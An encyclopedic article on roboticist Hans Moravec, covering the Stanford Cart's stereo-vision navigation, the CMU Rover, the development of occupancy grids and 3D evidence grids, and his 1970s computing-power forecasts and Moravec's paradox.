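# Hans Moravec: from the Stanford Cart to Carnegie Mellon and Seegrid

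## Early robots and the Stanford Cart, to 1980

Hans Moravec (born 1948) is an Austrian-born Canadian roboticist who did early work on robots that steer by camera, and who predicted that machines will match human beings and then succeed them. At Stanford University in the 1970s he programmed the Stanford Cart, a remote-controlled vehicle with a television camera, to find its way around obstacles. He directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 1980 to 2005, and in 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, which makes vision-guided vehicles for industry. His predictions reached a wide public through his books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998). *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, summarised an interview in which Moravec, aged 77, judged that AI was roughly on the course he had forecast.

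### Student robots

Moravec lived in Montreal from 1953 and built his first robot at age ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans Moravec biography*. In high school he won two science fair prizes, for an electronic "turtle" that followed light and a robot hand controlled by a tape. ROBUG, a machine of uncertain date, had feelers that carried 90 volts and switches that set whether light, touch and wind would wake it, attract it or repel it.

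Moravec studied engineering at Loyola College in Montreal from 1965, then mathematics at Acadia University in Nova Scotia, earning his bachelor's degree in 1969. Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans P. Moravec* gives 1971 as the year of his master's in computer science from the University of Western Ontario. His master's thesis was on a computer language for artificial intelligence, but he also built a small robot with whiskers and photoelectric eyes and controlled it from a minicomputer. He entered Stanford as a doctoral student the same year. His advisers were John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and Tom Binford, a computer vision researcher. Moravec knew the laboratory had a cart and had come specifically to work with it, but he did not know what condition it was in.

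### From lunar rover to laboratory cart

Les Earnest (2005), in *Stanford Cart*, credits James Adams, a graduate student in mechanical engineering, with building the cart in 1960 and 1961 to study how a person on Earth might steer a vehicle on the Moon. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to make the round trip, and Adams imitated this delay with a loop of magnetic tape. Drivers saw the effect of each turn too late and oversteered, so they could not control the cart reliably above about 0.3 km/h. Another student, Paul Braisted, added an analogue computer that put a bright dot on the driver's screen where the cart would be when the next command took effect. This raised the workable speed to 8 km/h. At that speed, the cart still travelled about 5.5 metres in two and a half seconds, so drivers could not avoid an obstacle that first appeared closer than that.

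Earnest, a research scientist at the AI laboratory, found the vehicle idle in 1966, with its radio links missing. Rodney Schmidt, a doctoral student in electrical engineering, spent more than two years restoring it, including 18 months on the television transmitter, and then programmed it to follow a white line at about 1.3 km/h. Earnest puts the computer's speed at about 0.65 million instructions per second (MIPS), a measure Moravec later used in his forecasts. Moravec explains in his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), that even following a white line was difficult for the machine because a raised camera takes in a great deal of high-contrast detail unrelated to the line.

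The next student, Bruce Baumgart, planned to draw pictures from a detailed computer model of the surroundings and find the cart's position by comparing them with the camera's view. The drawing went reasonably well, but the control link he rebuilt sent the cart the wrong way, left instead of right or forwards instead of backwards, about one time in three. In *Robot Vehicle Vision*, Baumgart (1972) described the project as "Still lacking a working robot that can move and see". Several other students took up the cart and dropped it within a year.

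Moravec redesigned the link until it worked, and began driving the cart around the grounds from his office by television. In October 1973 he misjudged the edge of a ramp by a few centimetres. The cart fell on its side and battery acid ran into the electronics. He spent nine months trying to repair the transmitter and then building a new one. A commercial replacement cost $4,000, roughly ten times what the laboratory had ever spent on cart hardware, and McCarthy agreed to pay only if Moravec first showed that he could do something useful with the pictures. In a month Moravec wrote a program that picked out distinctive patches in one picture, found them again in a second picture taken from another position, and estimated their distances. The "interest operator" in his thesis dates from this demonstration, and *Towards Automatic Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (Moravec, 1977) is an early published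 account of it.

Once the transmitter worked, Moravec got the cart to drive straight down a road by tracking points on the horizon. Avoiding obstacles was much harder because it required knowing how far away they were. Stereo vision calculates an object's distance from how much it shifts between pictures taken from different positions, and Moravec first tried to get those positions by moving the cart. His colleague Donald Gennery had written a routine that recovered the direction of the movement and the turn of the camera from the pictures alone. No such routine can recover the length of the movement, since a small scene seen from positions close together looks the same as a large scene seen from positions far apart, and the cart's wheels provided no measurement that could supply it. False matches between pictures also led to a wrong answer 10 to 20 percent of the time, too often for a journey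 of tens of steps.

Moravec got the idea for a solution from small lizards he kept in a terrarium. Their eyes sit on opposite sides of the head, so the two fields of view barely overlap, but before pouncing on a fly a lizard would fix one eye on it and sway its head from side to side. Moravec put the camera on a motorised track, with a slider assembly from the roboticist Victor Scheinman, so that he could shift it sideways by exactly known amounts while the cart stood still.

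The finished machine was about a metre in each dimension and weighed about 100 kilograms. The camera was its only sensor. Each picture was digitised as 240 rows of 256 pixels, in 64 shades of grey. The laboratory's shared KL10 computer, which Earnest rates at about 2.5 million instructions per second, did all the calculation. It could switch the drive and steering motors on and off for set lengths of time, but it received no measurement of how far the wheels had turned.

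### How the program worked

Before a run, Moravec parked the cart facing a wall painted with a grid of spots. A calibration program compared the spots' positions in the picture with those an ideal camera would have given, and fitted a polynomial to correct distortion in later pictures. He then drove the cart to the course by hand and typed in a destination, such as 50 metres ahead and 20 to the right. The program then repeatedly took pictures, located objects, planned a path and moved the cart forward about a metre.

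At each stop the camera slid along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures, 6.5 centimetres apart. The interest operator went to work on the middle one. Its job was to pick small patches that the program could find again in another picture. A blank patch is useless for this, and so is a plain edge, because every part of an edge looks like every other part. A corner is good. Moravec tested for this by adding up, over a small square window, the squared brightness differences between neighbouring pixels in each of four directions, and keeping the smallest of the four sums:

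$$I=\min\Big\{\sum(P_{i,j}-P_{i,j+1})^2,\ \sum(P_{i,j}-P_{i+1,j})^2,\ \sum(P_{i,j}-P_{i+1,j+1})^2,\ \sum(P_{i,j}-P_{i+1,j-1})^2\Big\}$$

Here $P_{i,j}$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. If a window straddles a vertical boundary between black and white, the horizontal differences are large, but the brightness does not change along the boundary, so the vertical sum is zero and the window scores zero. At a corner all four sums are large. The program kept a window only if no overlapping or adjacent window scored higher. This spread the chosen patches, about 30 of them, fairly evenly over the picture, which mattered because the program overlooked any object on which no patch fell.

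The test had known flaws. An edge lying halfway between two of the four directions gives four sums above zero and can pass for a corner. A worse problem arises where a distant object is partly hidden behind a nearer one. Their outlines cross in the picture and form what looks like an excellent corner, but the crossing belongs to no single object and has no definite distance.

To find each patch in the other eight pictures, the program searched from coarse to fine. It kept copies of every picture shrunk by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and described each patch by a 6-by-6-pixel window cut from every copy. In the smallest copy, about 15 pixels by 16, such a window covers a seventh of the whole scene. The program tried it in every position and took the best match to the next larger copy, where the matching area measured 12 pixels by 12. It searched that area with the next window, and so on down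 to full resolution. At each trial position Moravec compared the two windows pixel by pixel. With $u$ for the brightness of a pixel in one window and $v$ for that of its counterpart in the other, each measured from its own window's average, the score was

$$\frac{2\sum uv}{\sum u^2+\sum v^2}$$

Identical windows score 1. In Moravec's example, which used 8-by-8 windows, the method needed about 150 times fewer pixel comparisons than a search of the full picture. It was also less prone to false matches, because a patch's surroundings had to match before its details were considered, though about one match in ten was still wrong.

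The shift can then be used to calculate distance. For an ideal camera that slides sideways by a baseline $B$, an object at distance $Z$ shifts by $d=fB/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The cart's lens covered 60° horizontally. If 256 pixels span that angle without distortion, $f=128/\tan 30°$, or about 222 pixels. The table gives the shift for a near and a far object, and the distance the program would compute if it measured the shift one pixel too small.

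| True distance | Baseline | Correct shift | Distance computed after a one-pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 52 cm | 38.4 pixels | 3.08 m |
| 10 m | 52 cm | 11.5 pixels | 10.95 m |
| 3 m | 6.5 cm | 4.8 pixels | 3.8 m |
| 10 m | 6.5 cm | 1.4 pixels | about 33 m |

With the full length of the track, the same one-pixel error changes the distance estimate by 8 centimetres at 3 metres and by nearly a metre at 10. The error grows roughly as the square of the distance, $Z^2/fB$, because distant objects shift so little between images that one pixel is a large share of that shift. Neighbouring camera positions are so close together that they are nearly useless for measuring anything far away.

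Moravec's program used all 36 possible pairs of the nine pictures. For each pair, it added a bell curve to a graph, centred on the distance that the pair implied. The curve was narrower when the two pictures were taken from positions farther apart, and better matches counted for more. The horizontal axis was one divided by distance, on which a one-pixel error has the same width near and far. Curves from pairs of correct matches piled up in one place, while those involving a false match scattered. The program took the highest peak as the distance, or dropped the patch if no peak was high enough. Two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough to outweigh the wrong ones.

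No such redundancy protected the next step, in which the program worked out how far the cart had moved. Even a careful simulation of the motors predicted a move only to within about 20 percent, so the program had to measure the motion by sight. After each move it took nine new pictures and looked for the old patches in the new middle picture. This gave it one match per patch, across a change of view much larger than the slide of the camera. To weed out errors it used the fact that stationary objects keep their distances from one another. If the gap between two points had changed between stops by more than the expected error, at least one of the points was wrong. The program repeatedly deleted the point that disagreed most with the rest, until typically 10 to 20 remained. Then it looked for the rotation $R$ and displacement $t$ that best carried the old positions $p_i$ onto the new ones $q_i$,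 by minimising

$$\sum_i \frac{\lVert Rp_i+t-q_i\rVert^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Dividing by $\sigma_i^2$, the squared uncertainty of each point, gave near points more weight than far ones. Small errors in this result added up from stop to stop. Moravec checked for them using the cart's height, which the program also computed. Since the cart never left the floor, any change in the computed height was an error.

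To plan a path, the program drew a circle around every point high enough above the floor to be an obstacle and low enough for the cart to hit. Each circle was as large as the uncertainty in the point's position. The program treated the cart itself as a 3-metre circle. Adding the cart's radius to every obstacle allows the cart to be treated as a point. The shortest safe route then follows the path of a string pulled tight between the circles, with straight stretches that touch the circles and arcs around them. Finding this route means searching a network of tangent points. Moravec calculated that $n$ obstacles produce $4n(n-1)$ of these, or 39,600 for the hundred or so obstacles that a run could accumulate. He therefore used an approximation with only two network points per obstacle, one for passing clockwise and one for passing anticlockwise. On random test layouts of about fifty obstacles,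 it found the best route about 90 percent of the time and a slightly longer one otherwise. The cart steered like a car and could not turn on the spot, so the program also placed an imaginary obstacle on either side of it to prevent it from turning too sharply at the start.

### The trials of 1979

The complete system was ready two weeks before the laboratory had to leave its building. Moravec spent the first week fixing bugs and recalibrating, and the second filming obstacle runs. Each stop took 10 to 15 minutes of calculation, which at 2.5 MIPS meant roughly two billion instructions per metre of travel. The shared computer was free enough for this only on some nights between 2 and 6 a.m. and on some weekend mornings. The battery for the video system lasted five hours at most, about the time the cart needed to cover 20 metres.

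Moravec wrote in the preface to his thesis that the cart had completed "several" indoor courses of 20 metres, each in about five hours. His evaluation chapter is a better guide because he describes each run of the final week there: two long runs indoors, one outdoors, and two indoor false starts. In the first long indoor run, the cart wove around a chair, a large cardboard icosahedron and a cardboard tree, reached a cluttered wall after about 16 metres, and backed up several times to look for a way past. In the second, it made a tight turn around one row of obstacles and was lining up with a narrow gap in the next when Moravec had to stop it because the battery was running low and other users had begun to load the computer. He called both runs nearly perfect, which seems fair for the steering. Earnest's summary, in which the cart crossed a chair-filled room without human help, simplifies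 what happened in both runs.

The outdoor run started well, and the program located a chair directly ahead and several obstacles beyond it. But at almost every stop it underestimated how far the cart had moved. By the time the cart had rounded the chair, the map showed the same distant obstacles twice, in different places, and together the copies blocked a path that was actually open. Moravec restarted the program to clear the map. The cart's planned path then ran straight through a cardboard icosahedron four metres away, and the cart drove into it. He moved the obstacle aside by hand and the run continued. The cart later scraped past a cardboard tree that the program had detected only just in time.

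Moravec traced the trouble outdoors to the light. The camera's 64 shades of grey could not capture both white cardboard in direct sun and the deep shadow beside it. When the icosahedron filled a tenth of the view, the automatic circuit cut the signal so far that the background turned almost black. The cart was also so slow that shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops, and the interest operator tended to select their sharp edges. With few good matches left, the weeding step sometimes kept a group of false points that happened to agree and threw out the correct ones.

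Indoors, the failures came from smooth cardboard trees and rocks, which Moravec had made to resemble the output of a 3D drawing program, a choice he called a terrible mistake. The interest operator could find no features to track on their blank white faces. In both false starts the program registered a chair and a real potted cypress but missed a cardboard tree beside them and planned a path through it. Over all the trials it never missed a chair, but it missed the cardboard shapes about half the time. By contrast, Shakey, an earlier robot at the research institute SRI, worked among plain, uniformly coloured blocks and relied on their edges to see them. Moravec wanted his program to handle ordinary clutter, and its record with chairs suggests that he partly succeeded, though there were only five runs.

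When Moravec reviewed the data, he found that the failures came less from measuring distance than from what the program did afterwards. In every collision, it had correctly located a few points on the obstacle one stop earlier, then discarded them when it failed to match them after the move. Planning the path with those points before discarding any would have prevented the collisions, though the cart would occasionally have swerved to avoid obstacles that weren't there. To address the position errors, he added the cart's predicted motion to the step that discarded points, treating it as one extra, heavily weighted point. When he ran the revised program on the pictures from the outdoor run, almost all the errors disappeared. He never tried either change on the moving cart because the laboratory's new quarters were too cramped to drive it.

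The slowness was harder to fix. Getting usable pictures from a poor digitiser took about a third of the running time, and Moravec thought that better equipment and tighter code might make the whole program five times faster. He wrote that a robot servant or an automatic car would need more processing power than was then available. He and McCarthy disagreed about how much computing power intelligence requires.

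Other researchers reused parts of the program. Gennery used the interest operator and the matching routine in a program that found the ground in pictures of littered terrain. At Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's student Charles Thorpe put the interest operator into FIDO, a navigation program for a later robot, and built an improved version of the operator. Thorpe (1983), in *An Analysis of Interest Operators for FIDO*, found that the original, the improved version and several rivals performed almost identically. Moravec replaced the cart's map at Carnegie Mellon because a scatter of points cannot represent a clean wall or the smooth side of a cardboard tree. His new map, the occupancy grid, was divided into cells that each held the probability that something was there.

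## Carnegie Mellon and maps made of probabilities, 1980 to 2003

Moravec joined Carnegie Mellon's new Robotics Institute as a research scientist in 1980 and founded its Mobile Robot Laboratory the same year. He became a senior research scientist in 1985, a principal research scientist in 1993 and a research professor in 1995. Carnegie Mellon lists him as an adjunct from 2005, the year he stopped directing the laboratory. His main early sponsor was the US Office of Naval Research. In April 1981 it awarded him and his colleague Raj Reddy $2 million over three years for "Autonomous Underwater Robots", but Moravec spent the next three years working on a land robot.

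### The CMU Rover

Moravec first planned a three-wheeled platform with a camera like the cart's and better motor control, but he found this rather dull. Hari Asada, in the office next door, was studying robot arms whose motors turn the joints directly, without gears. He convinced Moravec that a mobile base could work as the shoulder of such an arm. The CMU Rover, later named Pluto, was therefore meant to carry cameras for vision research and eventually an arm.

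An ordinary wheeled vehicle can drive and turn but cannot move directly sideways. A robot arm is more useful on a base that can do all three. Pluto was a cylinder about a metre tall and 55 centimetres across, standing on three wheel assemblies that rolled and steered independently. The control program could make it follow any curve or spin on the spot by steering the wheels so that the lines through their axles met at a single point, the centre of the turn. Each assembly had one motor for rolling and one for steering, and each of the six motors had its own small processor.

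Most of the faults had ordinary causes. The glass disks that measured the motors' rotation broke. Each assembly had a pair of wheels joined by a differential gear. On a slightly uneven floor, one wheel took most of the weight while the other spun uselessly, so the team removed one wheel from each pair and locked the gears. Running the motors burned out about one transistor every half hour, because the manufacturer's ratings applied at 25°C and fell to a third at 100°C. Every repair meant taking apart tightly stacked motors, which could take weeks.

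The last fault was in the design. Pluto drove reasonably well with one assembly powered and the other two rolling freely, but with all three powered it shook and made grinding noises. A robot on a floor can move in only three independent ways (forwards, sideways and turning), but Pluto had six motors, each correcting its own errors independently. Small differences between them made the wheels push against each other, as if to stretch, squeeze or twist the floor. A Stanford robot of nearly the same size, with one motor for each kind of motion, worked with a similar controller. Moravec and Pat Muir, the student who identified the problem, proposed to combine the six motor motions mathematically into three useful ones and three harmful ones, and to hold the harmful ones at zero. They had only begun this work when Moravec (1984), in *Three Degrees for a Mobile Robot*, declared Pluto unsuitable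 for vision work until someone solved the problem. He called it a strategic error to make vision, his main goal, depend on the success of the secondary one.

His group had meanwhile built Neptune, a deliberately simple robot whose motors ran at the frequency of the mains supply and needed no correction. It was working three months after the group started building it. A later robot, Uranus, carried sonar sensors in the laboratory's mapping experiments.

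### From points to places

Neptune at first ran improved versions of the cart's point-tracking program. By 1984 the fastest took 30 to 60 seconds per metre on a 1-MIPS computer, but it was still fragile. Martin and Moravec (1996), in *Robot Evidence Grids*, put the failure rate at about one every hundred metres. They also wrote that the cart completed 30-metre courses three times out of four, a better record than Moravec's thesis describes. They thought such programs were fragile because they decide very early, from a small, noisy patch of an image, that an object exists at a definite place. Everything afterwards depends on that decision, and a few dozen points give too little further information to expose a mistake.

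The laboratory had to change its method because a point-tracking program could do very little with the readings from a cheap sonar sensor. In 1983 Denning Mobile Robotics, a small company that Moravec advised, contracted with the laboratory to navigate robots carrying sonar rangefinders that Polaroid had developed for focusing cameras. The device sends out a pulse of ultrasound and times the echo from the nearest surface. It measures distance to within about 1 percent, but its beam is 30 degrees wide, so a surface 5 metres away may lie anywhere on an arc 2.6 metres long.

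Moravec and his doctoral student Alberto Elfes decided to map places instead of objects, which led them to the occupancy grid, a map divided into square cells typically 15 centimetres wide. They published the method in *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar* (1984) and presented it at a conference the following year.

An echo carries two kinds of information. The space between the sensor and the echoing surface is probably empty, all of it, since anything there would have returned an earlier echo. On the arc at the measured distance, something is probably present, but in an unknown place. The sensor model is the rule that turns this into numbers. Suppose the sensor reports a distance $R$, with a typical error of $\varepsilon$. For a point at distance $\delta$ from the sensor and at an angle $\theta$ from the centre of a beam of width $\omega$, Moravec and Elfes set the confidence that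 the point is empty at

$$p_E=\left[1-\left(\frac{\delta-R_{\min}}{R-\varepsilon-R_{\min}}\right)^2\right]\left[1-\left(\frac{2\theta}{\omega}\right)^2\right]$$

for points nearer than the echo, where $R_{\min}$ is the shortest distance the sensor can measure. For points within $\varepsilon$ of the measured distance, the confidence that the point is occupied is

$$p_O=\left[1-\left(\frac{\delta-R}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\right]\left[1-\left(\frac{2\theta}{\omega}\right)^2\right]$$

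Both fall to zero at the edges of the beam. The reading gives no information about the area beyond the echo, so the map there doesn't change.

### The first way of combining readings

In this first version, every cell held two numbers, one for "empty" and one for "occupied", and both started at zero. A new reading $e$ of emptiness raised the "empty" number from $E$ to $E+e-Ee$, so two readings of 0.5 made 0.75.

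Evidence of occupation needed more care, because an echo implies only one reflecting spot somewhere on the arc. The program first reduced the reading's value in each cell according to how empty other readings had shown that cell to be. It then rescaled the values along the arc to sum to one before adding them to the map. Suppose an arc covers four cells with 0.25 in each, and other readings have shown two of them to be empty with a confidence of 0.9. The values in those two cells fall to 0.025, the total falls to 0.55, and rescaling gives about 0.45 to each of the other two cells and 0.05 to each of the empty ones. Combining readings from different positions in this way narrowed the arcs until walls and furniture appeared on the map. In the finished map, the program kept the larger of each cell's two values, one for empty and one for occupied.

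Neptune carried a ring of 24 sensors, spaced 15 degrees apart. A few hundred readings could be turned into a map of about 90 square metres in less than a second of computing, and the map located objects to within 30 centimetres. Neptune used such maps to drive the length of the group's cluttered laboratory, about 9 metres by 4.5, which took less than a minute of computer time. Martin and Moravec later wrote that the first grid program crossed the room every time, whereas the cart's program was still unreliable after ten years of development.

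On that drive Neptune estimated its position only from its own movements. Moravec and Elfes had also written a program to correct such estimates by sliding and turning a new map over an old one until the two matched, but they had not yet used it for driving. Trying every position could take much of an hour. The program cut this to about a second by comparing only occupied cells and searching shrunken copies of the maps first, as the cart's program had done with pictures. It found the robot's position to about 15 centimetres and its heading to 3 degrees.

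### The Bayesian version

Experience and an analysis by Ken Stewart, a researcher at MIT and Woods Hole, showed that one number per cell was enough: the probability $p$ that the cell is occupied. Moravec first updated this number with another improvised formula, and then replaced it with one derived from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let $o$ mean that the cell is occupied, $\bar o$ that it is empty, and $M$ a new reading. Then

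$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{P(M\mid o)}{P(M\mid \bar o)}$$

The last fraction is now the sensor model. It compares how likely the reading would be if the cell were occupied with how likely it would be if the cell were empty. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$L_{\text{new}}=L_{\text{old}}+\ln\frac{P(M\mid o)}{P(M\mid \bar o)},\qquad L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

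$L$ is called the log-odds. It is zero for a cell we know nothing about, positive for one that is probably occupied and negative for one that is probably empty. Suppose that two readings each imply a probability of 0.7 on their own, and a third implies 0.3.

| Step | Added to log-odds | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0.50 |
| First reading (0.7) | +0.847 | 0.847 | 0.70 |
| Second reading (0.7) | +0.847 | 1.695 | 0.84 |
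| Third reading (0.3) | −0.847 | 0.847 | 0.70 |

The readings can be combined in any order with the same result, and they can come from different kinds of sensor. A program can make one map from sonar and another from stereo vision, then add them cell by cell. In one of the laboratory's tests, sonar detected the edge of a barrel that stereo vision had missed because the edge barely stood out from the background, while stereo vision showed that an area sonar had marked as occupied was empty. A route planner could also use the probabilities directly, weighing the risk of collision against the length of the path.

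Martin and Moravec found that the two-number version performed about as well as the later one, with no significant difference between them, but the later one let them derive extensions from probability theory instead of inventing a formula for each.

The multiplication is valid only if, once we know whether the cell is occupied, an error in one reading doesn't make an error in the next more likely. A stationary robot can easily violate this condition. If a misleading echo implies a 0.7 probability that a cell is occupied and the sensor repeats it ten times, the formula raises the probability to 0.9998, although the robot has learned nothing after the first reading. The map also treats each cell separately, so it cannot record that an echo came from one of several cells. Moravec and D. W. Cho tried to account for this by making each update depend on what the map already contained along the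 beam. Their method took more computing and gave slightly worse results in the laboratory's early tests.

### Smooth walls

Errors that repeat were a serious problem in the corridor outside the laboratory. A smooth wall reflects ultrasound the way a mirror reflects light. Unless the beam hits the wall nearly head-on, the pulse bounces away and returns late or not at all, so the sensor registers open space where the wall is. The sensor model that Moravec had built by hand from Polaroid's specifications worked in the cluttered laboratory but failed completely in the corridor.

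He and Mike Blackwell, an engineer in the group, let a computer search for a better one. They drove Uranus down a corridor 1.2 metres wide, took 648 sonar readings, and drew the correct map by hand. For each trial sensor model the program built a map and compared it with the correct one. If corresponding cells had probabilities $a$ and $b$, they contributed

$$1+\log_2\big(ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big)$$

to the score. Two certain cells that agree score 1, a cell at 0.5 scores 0, and a confident mistake costs a great deal. A perfect map would have scored 578. After several days of adjusting nine parameters, the computer reached about 425, good enough for most navigation. A later model with 21 parameters reached 551, partly by filling in areas the sonar could not have sensed, which the scoring ignored.

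Martin and Moravec wrote that trained models worked nicely among mirror-like walls and "superbly elsewhere". But Ryohei Takada, who wrote his master's thesis in the laboratory, found that the training succeeded by giving each unreliable reading very little weight, which made the maps worse than they could have been in rooms where sonar was reliable. In 1993 Barry Brummitt used a trained model on another Carnegie Mellon robot, Xavier, to map 150 metres of corridor. Doorways and even water coolers are visible in the map, though errors in the robot's estimate of its own movement made the straight corridor look curved.

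### The third dimension

A flat map doesn't record height, so it shows a table as either its legs or its top, and a robot may try to drive under something too low for it. AFCEA's *Mobile Robots Learn Self-Reliance* reports Moravec's description of sonar robots that roamed the institute's halls unsupervised at night and often got caught under a potted palm.

Three-dimensional grids have millions of cells instead of thousands, and Moravec expected them to need about a thousand times as much computing. In 1991 he began a sabbatical year at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer manufacturer, to try them out. After seven months of programming, he had code that ran about a hundred times faster than he had expected, fast enough for an ordinary workstation. The main saving came from storing the evidence from each reading as a two-dimensional table and rotating it around the sensor's line of sight, which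 worked because the evidence is much the same all around that line. The program also updated only the cells inside the resulting cone.

Moravec added stereo vision during a 1996 sabbatical at Daimler Benz in Berlin. *Robot Spatial Perception by Stereoscopic Vision and 3D Evidence Grids* (Moravec, 1996) describes a program that used a descendant of the cart's interest operator to pick about 2,500 patches from each pair of pictures, compared with fewer than 50 for the original. When a patch had several plausible matches in the other picture, the program kept up to four. For each match, it added a narrow ray of evidence to the grid from each camera, marking the space along the ray as empty and the end as occupied. It weighted this evidence by the match's probability, so a wrong match left a faint smear in the map that later rays could erase.

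The program used 20 pairs of pictures of an office to fill a grid of 256 × 256 × 64 cells, about four million, covering 6 by 6 by 2 metres. Each pair took less than five seconds on a 100-MIPS computer. The map showed the curve of the chairs' armrests. Moravec judged the results "abundantly adequate" for very reliable navigation, but he based this on pictures of the map. He had moved the cameras around the office by hand, and no robot had used the map to navigate.

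From 1999 the US defence research agency DARPA funded an attempt to turn this into software that could run for months between errors. Moravec thought flat grids were not reliable enough for that, although many research robots used them successfully. With millions of cells, it was no longer practical to measure a correct map by hand, as in the corridor, so he found another way to tune the sensor model. The program projected the colours of the original pictures onto the occupied cells. A cell that matches a real object receives nearly the same colour from every viewpoint, while one marked occupied by mistake receives the colours of different parts of the background. The program adjusted the model to make each cell's colours as consistent as possible. By 2000 it was producing maps of eight million cells that looked like blurred photographs.

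Moravec (2001), in *DARPA MARS program research progress*, reported that his mapping program had learned a shortcut. It filled a metre or two of space behind every detected point and relied on other readings to clear it, so the filling stayed wherever no camera had looked. Two cameras side by side also could not measure the distance to a blank wall or a horizontal edge, such as a shelf. He therefore built a head with three cameras and a light that projected a texture onto blank surfaces, and took about 600 pictures along a 10-metre indoor course, with every camera position known to 2 millimetres. He used two overhead views to penalise debris left in hidden places.

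At first, fewer than half of the new distance measurements were correct, because tiny errors in camera alignment mattered much more with three cameras. Letting the program search two pixels to either side raised the figure to about 90 percent but made the program five times slower. Moravec (2002) reported in *DARPA MARS program research progress* that the grid had 512 × 512 × 128 cells, or about 33 million, and that each view took 11 seconds on a 1,000-MHz Macintosh, ten of them spent matching pictures. The map was good near the floor, where a robot most needs it. Higher up, the program sometimes put obstacles in the middle of the open hallway, at a false distance between a near corner and the wall behind it. Overlapping outlines had misled the cart's interest operator in much the same way.

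In that February 2002 report, Moravec estimated that he had finished about half of his three-year plan in two and a half years, and that the rest would take two or three more. He had not yet built equally good maps from a robot whose position was uncertain, or let a robot choose its own path while mapping. Early in 2003 he co-founded Seegrid to bring the method to market.

### Occupancy grids in 2026

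Occupancy grids are now a basic tool for robots that move through unfamiliar places. In *Memory-Efficient Boundary Map for Large-Scale Occupancy Grid Mapping*, Tang, Ren and colleagues (2026) write that determining whether a location is free, occupied or unknown is fundamental to avoiding obstacles and exploring, and they cite Moravec's 1996 work among the standard grid methods. Researchers also use grids that change over time to predict how other road users will move, as in *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2026).

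Memory is the main difficulty at large scale. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by eight, and a detailed map of a large area can need more than 120 gigabytes. A common remedy is to merge neighbouring cells that have the same state, which saves memory but makes each lookup slower. Tang and colleagues store only the boundary of the explored space and keep an ordinary grid only near the robot. With this system, a small drone flew about 1.25 kilometres through several floors of a building 280 metres long.

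Their method still treats each cell as independent of its neighbours. Methods that model how nearby places are related can estimate occupancy at any point, but in their basic form, computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which makes them too slow for most moving robots.

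## The books and the forecasts, 1975 to 1999

Moravec began making forecasts because his vision programs were so slow. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s the Stanford laboratory's PDP-10 computer was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time, let alone the work of a whole nervous system. He wrote a first version of the argument in 1974 and a longer one in 1976, three years before the cart's trials.

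### Raw power

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) started with one of the simplest operations in computer vision, which subtracts from each point in a picture the average brightness around it. Even with carefully hand-written code, the PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds to do this for a picture of 256 by 256 points. A picture of a million points would take 160 seconds.

He then estimated how much computing the human visual system does. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye can process about ten images a second. The visual cortex, which interprets them, is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation. If it computes as intensively as the retina, it performs 10,000 operations on million-point images every second. The computer took 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec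 reduced this estimate to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

A second method compared how many different states a brain and a computer could reach in a given time. Moravec treated the brain as 40 billion switches that could each change once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10's maximum was about 10 million bits a second. The ratio is four million to one, which he described as about a million.

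He thought the gap could close in ten years. The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years, and he expected cheap microprocessors to cut it a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars, which bought about a thousand small computers in 1976, would then buy the equivalent of a million of them.

Moravec compared AI to early aviation. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but an aircraft with a weak engine needs an almost perfect design, whereas "with enough power anything will fly". He argued that fast computers would let researchers try wasteful methods and improve the ones that worked. He blamed his colleagues' neglect of computing power on wishful thinking, fear for their funding and "scientific snobbery", by which he meant the hope of finding laws of intelligence like those of physics.

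McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster. He thought existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve it, and perhaps human-level vision too. But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

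McCarthy also used Moravec's own figures to argue against him. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, to process one picture fully. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and the laboratory's newer KL-10 could do the work in only about nine hours. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, McCarthy argued, Moravec could demonstrate it on a single picture. McCarthy called the claim that such solutions were known for most AI problems "simply false".

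This is a good answer to the claim that the methods already existed. It is weaker against Moravec's other claim, that slow computers stop people from finding those methods, because a researcher who waits nine hours for each picture can test very few ideas. Moravec's later work supports both men. The cart's long calculations left little opportunity for experiments. But doing the steps in a different order would have prevented its collisions, and the occupancy grid was a new idea that worked on the slow computers of 1984. The three-dimensional version of the grid needed faster computers.

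In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) later conceded that the belief that hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec observed that the hardest abilities to automate were the ones people use most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common sense. *Mind Children* (1988) contains the best-known statement of this idea, now called Moravec's paradox. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

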